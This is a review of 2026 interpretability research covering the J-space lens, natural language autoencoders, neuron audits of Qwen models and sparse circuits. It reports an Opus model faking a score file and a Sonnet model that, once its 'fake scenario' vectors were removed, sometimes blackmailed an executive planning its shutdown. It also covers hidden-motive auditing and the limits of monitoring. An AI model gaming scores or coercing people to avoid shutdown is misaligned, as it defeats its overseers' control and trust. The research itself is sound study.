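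To test whether this small part matters, they took 90 prompts with a hidden step and built a direction for that step without the lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that imply the same concept. They split the direction into a J-space part, which held roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, but this fell to 6% when they also held the relevant J-space values fixed, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through J-space.

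They also removed the ten most active J-space vectors at every token, across a range of middle layers. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge sentiment and extract facts from passages about as well as before. Its accuracy on prompts with a hidden step fell to near zero under the heaviest version of the removal. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on math word problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

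One of the best-explained behaviors in any Claude model does not appear in the J-space. When Sonnet wrapped text to a fixed width, the lens showed no character counts, and swapping the vectors for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When researchers asked Sonnet for the number of characters, the counts appeared and the same swap changed its answer. The lens can therefore miss an entire mechanism if the model runs it automatically, so an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the J-space cannot rule out a well-practiced bad habit.

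The evidence is strong at level 2 for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, because the swaps covered many prompts and the researchers tested the obvious alternative explanations. The study also provides some level 3 evidence. On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of Opus 4.5's lens in that order in successive layers, and patching experiments confirmed the order. But the study doesn't identify the heads and neurons that turn 21 into 42, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

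Most of the readouts for Opus 4.6 come from audits and are weaker evidence. In one transcript, a user asked Opus to improve a system's performance, and Opus edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as Opus typed the false values and "realistic" as it decided to make the edit. These words fit the behavior, but the researchers did not test whether removing them would change what Opus did.

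They did run such a test on Sonnet 4.5, in a staged scenario where the model could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Sonnet never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

### Replies to the workspace paper

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains replies that Anthropic invited and published. Nanda, one of the contributors, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B and was convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and considers it about as useful as sparse autoencoders but easier to make. He was less persuaded by experiments like the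 blackmail one, where a model that cannot easily say "fake" may reason differently simply because of what it writes. He also distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from those that find its algorithms, and puts the lens firmly in the first group.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, found that the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The comparison tested how well the lens predicts upcoming tokens rather than its ability to find hidden steps, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. Still, the result is a reason not to assume the lens works at every size. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether small models have a similar workspace.

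Critics also dispute how distinctive the workspace is. Gurnee and colleagues divide the layers into an early group with little readable content, a middle group that holds the workspace, and a final group that prepares the output. The writer Erik Hoel reported in the newsletter post *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* that open-weight models show no such clear division when analyzed with Anthropic's own code. He also pointed out that, by Anthropic's own account, the logit lens already captures much of the structure.

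In October, Anthropic described a revised version, the J++ lens, after finding that some positions add a lot of noise to the average. The J++ lens computes separate matrices for different groups of activations and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It was more reliable than the original at finding the hidden steps in reasoning.

Whether the workspace has any bearing on consciousness is a separate dispute, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) leaves open.

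### Is a readable summary an explanation?

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction proves only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, much as a street address identifies a house without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier evidence for this view from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's text was enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev concluded that the result mostly confirmed "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds that a score for the whole text doesn't establish whether any single claim in it is faithful.

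Bazzani and Mossing's results support this objection. On two tests, identifying the method behind a math answer and the period in which a book was written, the NLAs got worse later in training while reconstruction kept improving. In another test, Qwen3-8B saw 30 questions with the right option marked and then one with a wrong option marked, and the NLA's text had to show whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and better versions of the method did not help. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, even a perfect description of an activation would often fail to explain why the model gave its answer.

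The opposing argument is that a mechanism consists of variables as well as operations on them, so learning what a variable holds is part of understanding the mechanism, and often the part people need. Someone who asks why Opus replied in Russian may be satisfied to learn that it represented the user as a Russian speaker, particularly if this leads them to the faulty data. Summaries can also reveal things that other tools miss. Anthropic had AI auditors examine a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, without access to its training data. Auditors with an NLA identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those without one.

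The objection also partly applies to attribution graphs, because a transcoder may compute things differently from the model. Šekrst and Geld concede this but still prefer the graphs, because researchers can test a feature by changing it and observing the original model. By that standard, the J-space swaps are good evidence, and the NLA edits are weaker evidence of the same kind. Most of the verbalizer's sentences have not been tested this way.

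A summary that passes the test still describes only what the model represents at one point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that NLAs currently give no insight into "the algorithms a model implements". On this report's scale, a readable summary is level 1, a successful edit raises it to level 2, and level 3 requires another method.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to study a case where a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's text suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool and was relying on that. An attribution graph then showed that "ends in 91" features, active while Opus read the question, outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. The graph showed part of how Opus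 reached this one answer, though the researchers did not report changing those features to confirm it.

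## Neurons in Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3, 2026

Dictionaries, transcoders and natural language autoencoders all use a second network to interpret the model. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers mostly don't need one, because they can now understand most individual neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

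Cammarata helped build the case he now rejects. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In 2023 he started an OpenAI project that could explain fewer than 2% of a model's neurons.

### The image neurons that started the argument

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things, and they usually attribute this to superposition. If they are right, a network could pack its concepts together in many equally good ways, so we would learn almost nothing from which ones share a neuron. Cammarata suggests more ordinary causes: outdated architectures, weak tools, and neurons that branch into related meanings.

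Much of the original evidence came from InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014. One neuron, numbered 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had studied such neurons partly through feature visualization, in which an algorithm alters an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese report on the essay, the algorithm used shortcuts, adding whiskers and fur to its images because the training set contained many cats and dogs.

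Cammarata constrained the algorithm to stay closer to the way real photographs activate neuron 4e:55. He also looked at what suppresses the neuron most. He concluded that it detects a V shape that opens outward, as in a fox's face, a flame or the spray from a fireboat, and that round shapes suppress it.

In the 2019 circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought the feature was stored there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. Leiphone describes the "dog" neurons as detectors of anything symmetrical that faces the camera, which later layers use for both cars and dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

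Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 made sense, which Cammarata attributes to the architecture. With more modern design choices and the same training data and model size, he found that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt, which has residual connections that carry information past each layer. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable.

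He also tried to force superposition by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The layer has no residual connection, so information could not bypass it. The ten neurons came to represent broader concepts, not the mixtures of unrelated concepts that superposition would predict. For example, one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

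This is a sensible test, but perhaps not the hardest one, because curves occur in almost every photograph. In the toy network that Elhage and colleagues built, superposition appeared only when features were rare, so a layer full of rare, unrelated concepts might behave differently.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first responds to one thing, then also to related things, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw the neuron only in its final state might think it responded to unrelated things.

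The difficulty with this idea is that a patient reader can connect almost any two concepts through a few associations. Cammarata's best defense is that he also watched neurons develop during training. When he retrained the original InceptionV1 design and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, they spread to related concepts rather than jumping to arbitrary ones. The other defense is to test whether an explanation predicts a neuron's behavior on new text, since a made-up explanation should fail.

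### What "90%" counts

The main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles do one main job, often along with a few minor, related ones. Around 7% do two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In Qwen models, as in most recent language models, a neuron's activation is a product of two terms:

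a = SiLU(g · x) × (v · x),

where x is the incoming vector and g and v are learned. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is very negative. The first term therefore works like a gate, and the second mostly decides the sign. If g · x is 3, the gate is about 2.9, so v · x = 2 gives an activation of 5.7 and v · x = −2 gives −5.7. If g · x is −3, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is only about 0.3 in size either way.

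The neuron then adds its output vector, multiplied by a, to the residual stream, so strongly negative and strongly positive activations push the model in opposite directions. Each end, or pole, can have its own meaning. Counting poles rather than neurons is reasonable, but it makes the percentage look better, because a neuron with one clear job at each end counts as two clean poles even if the jobs are unrelated.

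The percentage also depends on whether the auditor counts weak responses. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting these responses gives more jobs per neuron. The auditor must also decide whether, for example, closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. Tools can add errors too. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated jobs turned out to be detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which the tool had missed because it looked only at earlier words.

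Cammarata warns against putting much weight on any single score. He treats the scores as a rough guide and kept them partly because early reviewers felt lost without a number. He puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97% for strong activations in the samples he examined more closely, but those samples were small.

There is much less evidence for Kimi K3. The essay's summary mentions "similar results" in models of up to trillions of parameters but gives no separate percentages, and it refers readers to a companion paper for details. That paper appeared on November 10 and studied a different model with 35 billion parameters. Until Goodfire publishes figures for Kimi K3, the neuron results support a record in the tens of billions of parameters.

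### The figures from 2023

Earlier studies could explain few neurons. In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and researchers tested how well it predicted the neuron's activations. According to the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half the variance in activations for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Cammarata describes that as the project's most generous measure. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, neurons were scored on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

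| Study | Model | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose explanation predicts over half the variance | 1.7% |
| Anthropic, 2023 | One-layer transformer | Median neuron on a 14-point rubric | 0 |
| Goodfire, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles judged to have one main job | about 90% |

DeepTech points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a measure of progress, because the models, tools and standards all changed. To pass OpenAI's test, an explanation has to match activations numerically, while a pole passes Goodfire's if someone judges that its responses belong together. A neuron could easily pass Goodfire's test and fail OpenAI's. Running the 2026 tools on GPT-2 XL would help show how much of the rise came from better tools and how much from cleaner models.

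### Modes and subcircuits

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), is more careful. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. To find which activations matter, the team set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd percentile of its range.

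A 2.9% rise would take a loss of 2.00 to about 2.06. Even a small rise in average loss can matter a lot, as the GPT-4 dictionary showed. The result shows that weak activations contribute little on ordinary text, but some unusual ability could still depend on them.

The second step changes what counts as a neuron's meaning. Tigges and colleagues define it by the neuron's role in the network and treat similarity between the texts that activate it as secondary:

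1. Take an occasion on which the neuron fires strongly.
2. Trace its subcircuit, meaning the earlier neurons that drove it and the later ones that used its output.
3. Work out from the subcircuit what the neuron was doing on that occasion.
4. Repeat for many occasions and group similar subcircuits into modes.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. The rest had a few modes. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The paper treats some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

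Defining a neuron's meaning by its role is an improvement, because the rest of the network responds only to the neuron's output, not to the text that caused it. But it makes the results hard to compare with older ones. If a neuron fires on two texts with nothing obvious in common, they fall into one mode when the model handles them the same way, whereas a reader in 2023 would have called the neuron polysemantic.

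### Testing the descriptions

AI agents write the descriptions. DeepTech explains that an agent looks at a neuron's activations, proposes a function, checks the neurons connected to it and designs experiments, including searches for counterexamples. Tigges and colleagues then tested the results in several ways:

- Detection. A model that sees only the description judges whether the neuron will fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
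- Simulation. A model predicts the neuron's activation at each token from the description, and the researchers substitute these predictions for the real values. In the strong range, this recovered 73% of the damage from deleting the neuron, as a share of the damage that anyone could have recovered.
- Input synthesis. An agent writes new text intended to activate the neuron. Some of this text activated it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

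Detection is the weakest of these tests, because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. Even a description as broad as "American places" would probably score well for the Colorado neuron. Gao and colleagues had found the same flaw with their "stop" feature. Input synthesis is impressive, but it mainly tests whether a description identifies what activates a neuron most strongly, and reveals little about the rest of the neuron's range. Simulation requires predicting the right activation strength at every token, and it still leaves about a quarter of the recoverable damage unexplained.

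According to DeepTech, the essay's own test used harder counterexamples. For 200 randomly chosen neurons, agents wrote passages that should activate the neuron and others with similar meanings that should not. Among the descriptions that the researchers could properly evaluate, 76% of the passages meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the counterexamples.

A capable agent might still find a plausible story for anything. Automated scores for dictionary features can be as high in untrained networks as in trained ones, so a natural control for neurons is a set of random directions in the same activation space. If random directions were just as easy to describe, we would learn more about the agents than about the neurons from these descriptions. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as a baseline in their analysis of modes, but did not state their three headline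 scores relative to it.

### Does this dispose of superposition?

Other work from 2026 is mixed. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. *NeuronScope*, from the same month, treats it as established that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns. It uses several AI agents to separate those patterns, and its explanations matched activations better than single-pass explanations did on three open models. Both papers could be right if the patterns *NeuronScope* separates are what Cammarata would call offshoots.

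Findings conflict more sharply on mixture-of-experts models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found their neurons significantly less polysemantic than those in ordinary dense models, and suggests that the router helps because each expert sees only a related subset of tokens. Cammarata found neurons in the two kinds of model roughly similar. If he is wrong, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was a favorable choice for the companion paper, although his estimates were also high for Qwen3-32B, which is dense.

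More importantly, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists ways this can happen. In the simplest, a model has no more features than neurons, but the features' directions don't line up with individual neurons, so each neuron responds to several features.

A model with clean neurons can still have superposition, and clean neurons may even require it. GPT-2 XL has about 307,000 neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. If most neurons in a model of this shape had distinct jobs and output directions, those directions would have to overlap, and this overlap is superposition.

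Cammarata's evidence is therefore strongest against one consequence of superposition, the claim that neurons are arbitrary mixtures. It is much weaker evidence that researchers can read the residual stream without a dictionary or a lens.

### Replies from the field

Leiphone reports that the OpenAI researcher known as roon called the essay an important moment in the history of science. MIT Technology Review collected several objections, which *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than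 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the news had limits and was not a full solution, and acknowledged that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. The companion paper tests the hunch quantitatively, which partly answers Potts but does not answer Hilton.

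In November, the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objected on different grounds, arguing that people want interpretability mainly to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and that an explanation drawn from ordinary text may not carry over. The post called for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The standard it proposed was whether the explanation predicts the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt.

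The work also matters commercially. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported talks between OpenAI and Goodfire, which had been valued at $1.25 billion in February. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. This commercial interest has no bearing on whether the results are right, but Goodfire has a lot to gain from a hopeful reading of them and has produced most of the evidence so far.

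### Most neurons, but which behavior?

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. A neuron's description covers when it fires and, in the companion paper, roughly how its neighbors use its output. Even descriptions of nearly every neuron may not explain a behavior, because a behavior usually depends on many neurons and on parts of the model that are not neurons.

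The most obvious gap in neuron descriptions is attention heads. The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small consists of 26 heads, so a perfect description of every neuron in that model would still leave out most of the explanation for how it picks "Mary" as the indirect object. Some quantities are also spread across many neurons, like the character count that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks along a curve.

Even when a behavior depends mostly on neurons, small gaps in understanding them add up. If it involves 100 poles picked at random, and 2% to 4% of poles are not understood, then on average two to four of the 100 would be unexplained, and the chance of understanding all of them would be between 2% and 13%. An explanation can still hold with a few parts missing, but researchers would have to test the whole circuit to show that those parts don't matter.

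Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. On questions like the one about Dallas that Lindsey and colleagues had put to Haiku, they found small sets of neurons that represented particular steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. Studying neurons directly requires no second network, so there is no transcoder to train and no risk that it learns a different algorithm from the model's. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) extends this work by searching for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviors, on the grounds that models reuse the same neurons across tasks.

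On the evidence scale, a tested description of a neuron is good level 1 evidence. Simulation raises it to level 2 for that neuron's own contribution. The circuits that Arora and colleagues traced are closer to level 3, though each covers one narrow task. Goodfire's agents have inspected as many as 100,000 attribution graphs, according to DeepTech, so the material for tracing behaviors in bulk may already exist. Goodfire has not yet published a traced behavior for Kimi K3.

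## Fuller explanations of much smaller models

Some researchers have deliberately studied models much smaller than Goodfire's, where they can trace a computation down to single weights, the parameters that multiply a number as it passes from one part of the network to another. This work would count as no progress under the largest-model measure.

### Training a model to be readable

In *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao's group at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing almost all of their weights to be zero. In an ordinary (dense) network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, so the network can spread a concept across many neurons. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes sparse networks as having many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

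The main change to training was to keep only the largest weights in each matrix, by absolute value, after every update and set the rest to zero. The researchers began with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. With MLPs of the usual width, they would have about 400 million parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-2 small. If 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, that leaves about 400,000, or about 1/300 of GPT-2 small's total, and both counts are far below Chinchilla's.

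The group wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python, and looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. They could switch off any node, meaning any neuron, any number in a query, key or value, or any place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off froze it at its average value over the training data. An optimizer searched for the fewest nodes that kept the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

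The researchers ran the same search on a dense model that predicted Python equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

### Closing a quotation

One task is to end a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this in four steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, so it detects a quotation. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
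2. An attention head in layer 10 (this model is deeper than most of them) uses the detector as its key and the type as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a constant positive number. The head therefore attends to the token with a large key, which is the opening mark.
4. The head copies the type to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they also take part in other computations. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data. The circuit's parts are still much smaller than those of the GPT-2 small circuit, which are whole attention heads with thousands of weights each.

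A harder task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The researchers found that the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and that a later head checks whether the average is high enough. The average shrinks as a list gets longer, so they predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

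Each of these explanations took about a day of a researcher's time. The group chose three tasks to explain by hand because their circuits looked simple. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models remain uninterpreted.

### Testing the sparse circuits

When the researchers froze everything outside each circuit at its average value, the model could still do the task, so the circuit was sufficient. When they removed only the circuit, performance collapsed, so it was also necessary. This is level 4 evidence on this report's scale.

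They rejected activation patching as a test because it can miss parts of a circuit. One task is to tell whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching one prompt's activations into the other would miss the components that copy the name. They also tried a stricter test, which replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes in the training data, and found it much harder to pass.

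A replication by a researcher in Anthropic's fellows program, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, again found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three language tasks, with a weaker result on the third. It also found a more serious problem, that pruning can produce a circuit that follows a rule the model had no reason to learn. In a nonsense task, the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

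Another task required a pronoun that matched the first of two people in a sentence. The sentences used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Pruning often found only this shortcut, which fails when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it could not have relied on the shortcut.

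The replication set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Its author blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. One reader suggested that an optimizer choosing among thousands of nodes to delete can find deletions whose errors cancel out, and recommended deleting random or deliberately unfavorable sets of nodes instead. This concern applies to any level 4 test in which an optimizer picked the parts.

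Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They set one MLP weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of its effect, while restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 10% in another sparse model had reliable rules, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

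### Cost, and a bridge to dense models

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability, because graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros waste that capacity. Gao's group expects that sparse models will probably never reach the frontier. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its circuits, but the group had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) covers models of about 416 million parameters trained to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. Its sparsest models have 90% of their weights set to zero, which still leaves about 42 million nonzero weights.

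The OpenAI group also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back at each layer. They found the sparse node that records the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

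This is level 2 evidence about the dense model. It doesn't establish that the dense model uses the same circuit, because the sparse model, like Olah's transcoder, could match the dense model by a different method. The group suggested training bridged models only on narrow but important behavior, such as deception or refusal, to save compute.

### Addition on a circle

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining models trained on a single small problem. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 30 gives 17. The model has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and about 226,000 parameters. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

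The researchers found that the model turns addition into rotation:

1. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, using cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. It does this for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention heads and MLP combine the two points, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. The score for each possible answer c is a weighted sum of five terms, cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each k.

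Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. For any single k, a few wrong answers also score above 0.99, but these differ from one k to another, so only the right answer scores highly on all five cosines.

This formula explained 95% of the variance in the model's scores. When the researchers used the formula's scores in place of the model's, the loss fell to about a fifth of its original value. Removing any one of the five frequencies worsened the model's performance, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. The explanation also accounts for why the model memorized its examples early but didn't generalize to new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump called grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit had been forming since about pass 1,400. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes later work that treats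 grokking as a competition between memorizing and general circuits, and that correctly predicted new effects.

Even this account described only what goes into the MLP and what comes out, not how the neurons turn one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this step for a related model that adds modulo 59 with fixed attention. Each neuron contributes something like a thin rectangle, and the rectangles' areas add up to approximately the area under a curve, which equals the cosine the model needs.

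### Understanding measured by the length of a proof

To test how complete an explanation of a model is, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposed using the explanation to prove that the model is accurate. Proving accuracy without understanding the model requires running it on every input. An explanation can make most of that work unnecessary, so a better one should allow a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

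"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 tiny transformers trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to. The paper uses 102 proof strategies that rely on this explanation to different degrees. Each proof gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

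| Proof | What it uses | Approximate operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The model's separate paths, and the fact that order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of guaranteed accuracy. The shortest proofs lose much more, because the explanation does not fully match the model. A proof has to assume that every part it doesn't explain does as much harm as possible, so pruning cannot benefit from a lucky cancellation. The usual circuit tests instead set those parts to an average. The guarantee also depends on the proof writer's skill. Without one algebraic trick,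 a sub-cubic proof guaranteed only 34.9% accuracy, even though the understanding of the model was the same.

Proofs can also decide between competing explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies models trained on a generalization of modular addition. It converts its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs, and its own gives stronger guarantees with shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this test as suitable for explanations found by any method.

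### What happens as models grow

The proofs scale well to longer inputs but much less well to models with more components. Each extra number in the list multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64, which soon makes brute force impossible, but adds little to the computation needed for the cubic proof. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, each simplification introduced a small error, and they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, too large to be useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up in a real network. Yip and colleagues had a milder version of the problem with a single MLP, where the real error was 3% to 5% but they could prove only upper bounds of 48% to 70%.

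Gross and colleagues suggested giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has taken this approach. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC asks researchers to estimate a model's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as they could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of compute.

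One 10-parameter model finds the smaller of two numbers. ARC derived from its weights that it should err about once in 13,000 tries, which matches the measured rate. ARC considers a 32-parameter model more or less fully understood, but despite substantial effort has not fully explained a 432-parameter model that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. The researchers know what several of its 16 neurons compute, but cannot use this to estimate its 95.3% accuracy well. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August talk, Hilton (2026) still described such models as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

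### Do small models resemble the ones people use?

A model trained only to add may have little in common with Claude or GPT. Nanda and colleagues cautioned that larger models use more and larger circuits, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work. Small changes can matter even among tiny models, as in the model with fixed attention that Yip and colleagues studied, which uses a different algorithm for modular addition, the "pizza" algorithm. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the forum announcement of *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, pointed out that a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao's group acknowledges that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

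The group replies that sparse and dense models may share common circuit patterns at every size, so researchers could learn from small models what to look for in large ones. As evidence, it notes that sparse and dense models do badly at predicting the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points. But two different mechanisms could produce this similarity in results. The long-list failure is better evidence because the researchers predicted it from a circuit and then found it in dense models, although a different mechanism could also cause it. A mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku also loosely resembles the one in the addition model. Haiku rotates a curve of character counts to decide where to end a line, and the addition model rotates points on a circle.

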